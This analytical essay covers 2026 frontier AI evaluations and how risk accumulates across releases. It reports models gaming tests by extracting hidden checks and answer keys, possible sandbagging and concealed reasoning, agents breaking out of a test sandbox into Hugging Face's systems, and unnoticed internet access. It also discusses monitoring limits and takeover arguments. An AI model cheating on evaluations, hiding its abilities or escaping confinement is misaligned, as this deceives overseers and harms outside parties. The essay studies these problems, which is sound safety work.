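### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make a score too high or too low, depending on how the testers treat it. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

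METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software set-up. It sometimes extracted information about the hidden checks or the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
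|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the test's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This understates a model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

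The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. It is also far larger than the 2.8-fold safety buffer that would cover six months between tests. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, and a developer couldn't reasonably base a threshold decision on any of them.

The best way to score a run in which the model cheats depends on the threshold. A model that finds the answer key to a test of automated AI research has not shown that it can do the research. In a cybersecurity test, however, getting around the test's protections may itself be evidence of the dangerous skill, so marking the run as a failure would discard information the developer needs.

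METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. This was a sensible use of the remaining evidence, but the test designed for the question contributed little to the answer. An argument from the trend would also be most likely to fail when one model makes an unusually large advance.

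Testers can reduce the problem by fixing the faults that models exploit and by wording the rules more carefully, since METR believes that prompts and instructions affect how often a model cheats. But clearer instructions may not be enough, because METR found in its 2025 work that models cheated even though they knew this went against the user's intentions.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check this reasoning for signs that the model is cheating, has recognized the test or plans to fail it. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, because a summary might leave out the relevant sentence.

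In 2025 METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell when they used one. If a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, the monitor could almost always tell from that reasoning. This is good evidence that a model's complicated scheme would show up in its written reasoning, but weaker evidence about simple decisions. METR argued that hiding a misaligned goal might be simple enough to need no written reasoning.

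Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. If a developer penalises a model for writing about misconduct, the model may learn to stop writing about it without changing what it does. Anthropic first told METR that the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. thezvi lists considerable grading pressure on models' reasoning among the problems Anthropic disclosed in August 2026.

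That correction came out of an assurance checklist, which is a set of statements that outside testers ask a developer to confirm because their conclusions depend on them. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- no training had quietly reduced an ability relevant to the thresholds;
- METR knew of every tool or technique that would substantially change what the model could do;
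- nobody had rewarded the model for making its reasoning look innocent;
- no version of the model had played dumb during training, while monitoring that should have caught this was running;
- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

A tester with ordinary access could hardly discover these facts alone. The last item directly addresses the elicitation gap, at least as far as the developer has closed it. But a checklist depends on the developer's honesty and on how well it knows its own training, and the mistake about training pressure suggests that even an honest developer can be wrong about its training. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time of its review it had interviewed only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

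METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice something worse. METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer whose incident count falls therefore has to find out whether its model has improved or its monitoring has stopped working, and METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing cannot settle this.

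### Anthropic's argument about hidden capabilities

Anthropic has made the most explicit case that its tests would reveal serious problems. The central claim of its August 2026 analysis of misalignment is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", its term for a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate it and limit the harm it does.

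Anthropic tested the skills its models would need to hide misconduct. It found them poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. If the models can't hide misconduct well, the absence of certain kinds of misconduct from the record is evidence that it didn't happen. Anthropic admits that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities.

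A model good at hiding its capabilities could hide that skill too, as thezvi points out, although he thinks the claim is probably true for now. This objection weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it, because unless the skill appeared all at once, earlier models would have been partly good at it and would have made clumsy attempts that someone noticed. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to rely on experience with its previous models. This is also why one of the limits it lists, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, is so important. The other limits are that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, that evaluation awareness may be more common, and that some misalignment may appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find.

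Thezvi's other objection is about the people monitoring the models. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 cases, and Anthropic didn't notice until events at OpenAI prompted a review of old records. The models didn't need to be especially good at concealment to go unnoticed. So even if a developer is right that its models are bad at hiding what they do, it can still miss their actions if nobody checks the logs in time.

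Anthropic has become less confident since the spring. Its April assessment of Mythos Preview, as quoted by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. By September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Outside scrutiny of the August argument has been fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

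The current danger may be small even if testers can't catch a model that hides its abilities. Redwood's post suggests that models at the level of Mythos are unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if the assessments are unreliable. METR also considers limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophe than alignment for current models, though it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. But testers need to measure capability to know how long that barrier will last, so a model that successfully understated its abilities would make the barrier look stronger than it was.

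## Crossings and failures recognised only afterwards

If tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may find out only from later events, such as a change in a long-running trend or a break-in by the model. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. In February 2026 the company rated the risk in this field very low. In November it declared the threshold met, eight days after admitting that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only in hindsight.

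### What Anthropic counts as a doubling

According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic planned in early 2025 to add protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, or if it made AI systems scale up too quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic had changed both conditions in its policy. The first now requires that a model be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and the second concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

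Anthropic counts the pace as doubled if a single year brings the progress that would have taken two years at the baseline pace. Zinner sets out the details:

- Anthropic compares the current pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to its research, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computation. Zinner gives no figure for "substantial".
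- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will speed progress up even more.
- Anthropic may either observe the doubling or expect it.

Anthropic also warns that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them staff work and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the staff twelve times as fast, their 50 days shrink to about four, but the project still takes about 54 days, so progress is about 1.85 times as fast. Even infinitely fast staff could only double the pace, unless AI also reduced the waiting by helping them choose better experiments.

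Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The plan still depends on someone noticing when Anthropic has reached the threshold.

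### The February survey

Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The argument rested partly on a survey of how employees used Opus 4.6.

METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

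It accepted the conclusion because of what had happened since the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. This was reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, and the February verdict was probably right. But the best support for that verdict was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

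### Early signs that are hard to read

A lagging indicator can be accurate and still come too late to help. Suppose a developer's models have been gaining 15 points a year on a benchmark index, and the pace of research then doubles. Suppose also that the faster research takes four months to reach finished models, whose scores then pull ahead of the old trend by 1.25 points a month. If individual models normally land within four points of the trend, it takes a little over three more months for one to stand out. The developer therefore notices the change about seven months late, after making fourteen months' worth of progress at the old rate.

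The developer would still have to find out why. After Anthropic released its model Mythos, Todd thought, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up, because Mythos was a single data point and an unusually large increase in training computation might have explained its results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024, but it needed benchmarks covering several generations of models to show this.

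Measures of the research itself should change sooner. One is the amount of code Anthropic's staff add to its codebase per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure in several economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His result assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

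Staff can also estimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold gain in its title. It guessed, with low confidence, that AI had made researchers' work about 1.55 times as fast, and expected well-informed Anthropic employees to put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. About six months after METR criticised the February survey, Anthropic published an alternative based on work records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

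All of these figures rose early enough to be useful. But none measures how much faster the models were improving, which is what the threshold concerns. Claude could lead a quarter of a company's research tasks while the other three-quarters still limited how fast its models improved.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August. As thezvi points out, the report covered the period only up to 15 July, so it was already a month out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security readers, adds that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on indicators of its overall pace.

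In the public version, Anthropic wrote that these indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up had come from causes other than AI, but believed AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

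The public statement that the factor was below 2 was accurate, since the figure was 1.97. But the gap is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right, because a reader of the public version could easily have supposed that Anthropic was at 1.3.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not. Models can cross such a threshold while posing little risk, because a threshold set early enough to give warning will be crossed before the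 danger is great.

### METR's estimate for October

METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

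The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The study, as quoted by thezvi, found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The public had never seen three of the models behind this estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to thezvi. An outsider who relies on released models will therefore recognise an acceleration later than the developer does.

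The estimate also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, making later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

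The figures in circulation measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff estimates of their own productivity with Anthropic's best internal model | The Indian Express |
| 8 times | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 | Kwa |
| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, compared with the period before October 2025 | METR |
| 1.55 times | A guess at how much AI speeds up researchers' work | Redwood Research |
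| 1.4 times | METR's benchmark estimate with all developers' models included | Bot Mutiny |

Only the benchmark estimates measure the pace of progress, and even they don't establish whether Anthropic had met its threshold. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI has added about 0.72 times the old rate and other causes about 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at 1.18 times the old rate, and its actual pace is only about 1.6 times that. On a strict reading of the first baseline, Anthropic had therefore not doubled its pace. Doing so would require an overall pace of about 2.7 times the old rate.

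Anthropic may not have intended the strict reading, which requires the pace to be double what it would be without AI. On that reading, AI accounts for the whole doubling, so there is little reason to add that it should account for a substantial part. A looser reading, which compares the pace with the historical rate, puts Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed it. Someone could accept every measurement in the study and still disagree with her about what the policy means.

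### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to publish a prospectus listing the risks for investors. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. Zinner compared the passages about the threshold.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On 2 November it added that this had happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amendment on 10 November, it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*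 (2026) notes that the same amendment set a price range for the shares.

The day before, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold and did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers, but the declaration was about the overall pace and future models.

It is harder to know what changed Anthropic's mind in those eight days. METR's study came out on 5 November, but Anthropic already had the data behind it. The National Law Review lists questions from the regulator, new business developments and managers' choices about disclosure among the reasons companies revise a prospectus. Companies also have a legal interest in warning investors too much rather than too little. The revised wording is good evidence of Anthropic's official position, but weaker evidence that something happened inside the company in early November.

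Counting expected doublings was a sensible way to deal with lagging indicators, and Anthropic could have used it sooner. The rule was in the policy by July. In August the private report gave a central estimate just below two, with a higher figure plausible. Anthropic was close to the threshold, its models were improving and AI was doing more of the research, so it had good reason to expect to cross it soon. But it thought its estimate was probably too high, and if it declared a threshold met based on a forecast that later failed, its next declaration would be less credible.

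If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, the declaration came nearly four months late. At double the old pace, Anthropic would have made almost eight months' worth of progress in that time.

Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the declaration. Anthropic did not name the models it meant or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy "in the coming weeks". On 12 November Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was then still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold and said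 further reports would follow.

### What the Hugging Face breach showed

OpenAI's agents probably broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to the company's August 2026 technical report. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July. For about a week, OpenAI did not know that a test had reached another company's systems.

O'Brien (2026) argues in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* that such breakouts reveal flaws in evaluations rather than rogue models. The case for this reading is strong. OpenAI had told its agents to hack as part of a test and had switched off its production safeguards. The test environment was supposed to keep them away from real targets but failed. METR, which investigated the incident, concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. That is a familiar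 kind of cheating, carried much further than usual. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in even with agents equally capable and willing to cheat.

The breach depended on the agents' abilities as well as the faulty test set-up. A weak model in the same environment would probably have done nothing with the same opening. Together, the agents could do at least this much against a real company, and a tester who measured one agent at a time might have missed that. As models become more capable, a mistake in confinement that used to be harmless can lead to a break-in.

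The breach is much less informative about OpenAI's Critical threshold. Whether the agents crossed it depends on how well defended the targets were and how much of the attack the agents managed without help, and a successful intrusion into one company doesn't establish either. Accidents rarely show whether a model has crossed a threshold, because nobody designed them as tests. OpenAI had better evidence for its Critical verdict on Astra in September, because its experts chose hardened targets and knew what protections the model had to defeat.

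The main lesson of the breach was that OpenAI's confinement did not work, though the company had relied on it when judging a model safe enough to test. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

### Eleven months without a working filter

A safeguard failure can go unnoticed when no attack exposes it. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. It then revised upward its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but still rated that risk no higher than "low".

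Anthropic had approved releases on the mistaken assumption that the classifiers were screening all the conversations they were meant to screen. A release could therefore have been less safe than Anthropic believed, even if the assessment of the model's biology skills was entirely correct.

How much harm the gap could have done depends on how many conversations escaped screening, whether other safeguards covered them, and whether anyone dangerous discovered the gap, so the harm can't be judged from the gap's length alone. Most users never ask about weapons, and a gap that nobody knows about is harder to exploit than a published jailbreak.

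The time the fault went unnoticed is some evidence about Anthropic's checks. If the company had had a 50% chance of noticing the fault each month, the chance of missing it for eleven months would have been about one in 2,000. At 25% a month, it would have been about 4%, and at 10%, about 31%. Unless Anthropic was very unlucky, its checks were poorly suited to finding this kind of fault. One discovery can't show how well the checks find faults in general, because faults that a company fixes within days attract less attention.

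A developer can look for such gaps, for instance by regularly sending forbidden test requests through every route customers use to reach the model. This is much easier than measuring a dangerous capability, because the developer already knows what the filter should block and can tell at once when something gets through.

### What a late discovery can still put right

The harm from recognising a crossing or failure late depends on whether the developer still controls the model. If it hosts the model on its own computers, it can tighten the filters, suspend accounts or withdraw the model altogether, so people are exposed to the danger for a limited time. If the developer has published the weights, or a thief has copied them, it can only warn others and help them prepare.

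After a cyberattack, defenders can often patch the software, replace passwords and rebuild machines. But they can't make stolen data secret again or undo the harm caused by shutting down a hospital. Finding a model's dangerous ability a week earlier could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even when the software flaw is easy to fix.

A developer cannot take back dangerous biological information once someone has received it. A more accurate capability assessment is of little use once a pathogen is spreading, but there may be time to act before then, because even someone with good instructions needs materials, a laboratory and probably months of work. A developer that searches its records as soon as it finds a gap might identify a suspicious user before that user has made anything. It can do this only if it has kept the relevant conversations and can recognise the few that matter.

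Automated research is different again, because the first result of crossing the threshold is faster progress. Anthropic can slow its later work, and METR's judgement that the July models carried little risk suggests any late recognition in 2026 did limited direct harm. But Anthropic can't recover the time that the old pace would have given it to strengthen its defences. If its present models have built much of the next ones, it also needs to know whether they did the work honestly.

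Anthropic checks its agents' work afterwards as well as beforehand. Its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff see about 50 of the most serious cases, according to Mint. People therefore examine roughly one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be enough to find crude sabotage, but a subtler act could remain in the records until somebody had a reason to look for it.

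Anthropic warned investors that as Claude takes over more of the company's research, Anthropic may lose sight of some processes, and people may then struggle to understand and control them. Its policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records all critical development work and uses AI to search the records for threats from people and AI systems. If Anthropic discovered a problem months late, it could use these records to identify the models and training runs involved, and perhaps retrain from an earlier version. Without the records, it might not know which of its current models to distrust.

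## How risk adds up over many decisions

A developer that discovers an error late has usually made more decisions by then, as Anthropic had when it noticed the gap in its filters. A small chance of disaster may be acceptable once, but frontier developers take such chances repeatedly. The total risk depends on whether their decisions would go wrong for the same reason or separate ones, and on whether models become dangerous faster than developers learn to control them.

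### The risk of one decision

Amodei objects to treating AI development as a throw of dice, and he is right that the odds aren't fixed. But a developer is still gambling if it goes ahead without knowing something that determines whether a disaster happens. The risk is negligible for a small update to a weak model, but it may not be near a capability threshold.

Suppose a developer has judged a model to be below a threshold. Let *f* be the chance that this is a false clearance, and *d* the chance that the crossing then leads to disaster. The risk of the decision is

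*p* = *f* × *d*.

If *f* is 5%, roughly the figure in the earlier worked example, and one missed crossing in five ends in disaster, *p* is 1%. If only one in fifty does, *p* is 0.1%. Two people who agree about the tests can therefore have estimates of *p* that differ tenfold, because they disagree about attackers, safeguards and how the model will behave.

This formula covers only false clearances. A full estimate has to add the risk that safeguards fail, which was the danger when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating it Critical. It also has to add up the different routes to disaster. Raymond Arnold stressed in *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* that any one of them is enough to cause one. Five independent routes with a 0.2% chance each give a total of about 1%.

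### Repeating the decision

If each decision has the same chance *p* of disaster and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* decisions safely is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A 1% risk per decision adds up to about 10% over ten decisions and 39% over fifty. A company that makes eight releases a year would reach fifty decisions in a little over six years, or in almost seventeen if only its three hard decisions a year carry the risk. To keep the total risk over fifty decisions to 1%, the company would need a risk of about 0.02% per decision, or one in 5,000, which is far lower than its tests could establish.

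Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose every release depends on the same unknown fact, such as whether the usual way of aligning models really works. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance it doesn't, in which case the first release ends in disaster. The total risk is then 5% whether the developer makes one release or fifty. Treating the releases as independent 5% risks would wrongly give a total of 40% after ten releases and 92% after fifty.

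In a less extreme version, the flawed method gives each release only a 10% chance of disaster. Ten releases then carry a total risk of about 3.3%, and the total can't exceed 5% however many releases there are. After ten safe releases, the developer can lower its estimate of the chance that its method is flawed from 5% to 1.8%.

The risk may also grow as models improve. In the following example it starts at 0.1% and doubles with each generation.

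| Generation | Risk in this generation | Total risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 23.4% |

Almost half of the total risk comes from the eighth generation. A developer that was equally careful every time would therefore put most of its effort into the generations that add the least risk. It would do better to move quickly through the early generations and pause longest in the late ones, provided it could tell which generation it was in.

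### Danger between decisions

A model that stays in use can also cause harm in the months between decisions, so a developer runs a risk even when it makes no new ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control, calls this risk "state hazard". A hazard is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A hazard of 1% a month gives *H* = 0.12 after a year, or a probability of about 11%.

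*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes the speed of progress and the effect of safety research. Its formula for the hazard is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *F*′] × *e*^(−*S*),

where *F* is the capability level and *F*′ the speed at which it is rising. The term *h* is the danger of being at that level, *k* is the extra danger from moving quickly, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The paper assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

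*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress. If developers first did an extra year of research, and this cut the hazard to 36% of its original level, the probability would fall to 39%. The 36% is an assumption, however, and if the research removed only a tenth of the hazard, the probability would still be 71%. The formula also assumes that knowledge gained from weaker models protects against stronger ones, which some of the most worried critics deny.

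### What a clean record is worth

The thirty safe releases in the earlier calculation do not rule out a risk of a few per cent per release. A developer would need about 3,000 safe releases in a row to show with 95% confidence that the risk per release was below 0.1%.

Even that assumes every release carries the same risk. In the doubling example, a developer has an 88% chance of getting through seven generations without disaster, then faces a 12.8% risk in the eighth. The developer should have expected this good record, which provides almost no evidence about the next model's safety.

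Engineers who work on self-driving cars have tried to calculate how much past safety should count after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in a city in winter and is about to drive there in summer. In its example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 in summer. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

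The car itself does not change in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. An AI developer changes the system with every new model, usually making it more capable, so the assumption that the change makes things no worse is itself in dispute. If thirty past releases were discounted as evidence at the same rate as the winter driving, they would count as fewer than four. The true rate could be higher or lower, but there is no good reason to assume that all thirty count in full.

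Assessors can also draw too much confidence from experience if they treat similar tests as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that this assumption can produce the highest confidence that an assessor's beliefs allow. Without that assumption, a cautious assessor's confidence rises at first but can eventually fall as the failure-free tests continue. One way to understand this is that a very long run of successes starts to look like the same test repeated many times.

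A release is much more than one trial, because millions of people may use the model for months. This use gives good evidence about common failures and about misuse that many people attempt. It gives much weaker evidence about a rare, skilled attacker, or about a model that behaves well because it has had no opportunity to gain by behaving badly.

### A ladder in the dark

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe that the next step in AI development could kill everyone. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes an analogy from their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which every AI company "is climbing a ladder in the dark". Each rung brings a company five times as much money as the one before, from $10 billion up to $1.25 trillion. Nobody knows which rung is the top one, but if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone.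 Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that "if we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die".

In terms of the formula, the position of the fatal rung is one shared unknown, which the climbers test with every step. If the fatal rung is equally likely to be any of the next ten, the first step carries a 10% risk. After five safe steps, the risk of the next one is 20%, and after nine, the tenth is certain to be fatal. The risk rises even though the ladder has not changed, because each safe step leaves fewer places where the fatal rung could be.

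The ladder image also explains why a company might keep climbing. If it counts only its own money and values its destruction at zero, a rung worth five times as much is a good bet whenever the chance of surviving is better than one in five. Everyone else shares the risk without getting the money. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who want to survive should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole would. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The model implies that better safety techniques may not always reduce the total risk, since such actors may respond by taking bigger gambles.

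The conclusion that everyone dies depends on a fatal rung existing and on the climbers learning nothing that would make it safe. If there were only a 10% chance of such a rung, repeated climbing could not raise the risk above 10%, though that may still be far too much. In *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, an exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, one side argues that nobody can be more than 90% confident in every assumption needed for a race to superintelligence to go well. The other side correctly answers that the book does not claim a 10% chance of ruin. Such a chance is reason for great caution, but it is not enough to support the title's claim that everyone dies.

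### The first dangerous attempt

To argue that some level of AI capability would be fatal, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a period Before, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and a period After, when a superintelligence could succeed if it tried. Their argument rests on the claim that systems have to be aligned Before and stay aligned After, in conditions that developers could never test safely.

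The supporting text for the book, reproduced in the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares this to making a colleague dictator of a country. If someone first tested him as mock dictator of a town, he would know that the townspeople could remove him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army. An AI system that cannot take over has a similar reason to behave well.

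This argument holds even if alignment is not especially hard. The method that worked on the last model might need only a small repair to work on the next, and researchers might find that repair in an afternoon if they could watch the method fail. But if the first failure is fatal, they won't have the chance. Fixing many earlier problems may not be enough for the same reason. Participants in the same discussion pointed out that the final test of better monitoring comes only when a system really could take over, because a real opportunity is hard to fake.

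Learning theory gives this argument some support. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) notes that nearly all of the theory assumes a learner can recover from any error, and can therefore try everything. The paper describes an agent that avoids this assumption by asking a mentor for help, and that needs the mentor less as it learns. Developers of a system more capable than any before it have no such mentor, because nobody has already run a system like it safely.

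Engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares mention space probes, whose designers had strong theories of the conditions the probes would face. They think AI research has no comparable theories.

### Several developers, one release

So far *n* has been the number of decisions one company makes. If four companies each make ten decisions, and each decision carries a 1% risk, the total risk is 33%. People outside those companies share the consequences of all forty decisions.

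Disagreement between companies adds to the risk. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine several agents who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error, so a harmful action still happens if even one agent is too optimistic about it. The chance of this is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of agents and *p* is the chance that a given agent misjudges the action.

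They illustrate this with an action whose true value is −1, which agents estimate with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, even though none of them is greedy or biased. In a further example, they calculate the threshold each agent should use to get the best result for the group. With two agents, each should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1.

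AI developers are less independent than these agents. They read each other's system cards and often use the same outside evaluators, which should make them disagree less. If all four always erred together, the chance of a wrongful release would fall back to 16%. On the other hand, developers compete for customers, and the model leaves out self-interest.

The unilateralist's curse can also produce too much caution. If every release needed all developers' consent, one overly pessimistic developer could block a good release. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. This is a good objection to requiring consensus for every new product, but a weaker one when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because other developers can't reverse that decision even after showing it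 was wrong.

### Learning from gradual release

The most common objection is that developers learn from each release and make the next one safer, so *p* falls over time. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many generations follow.

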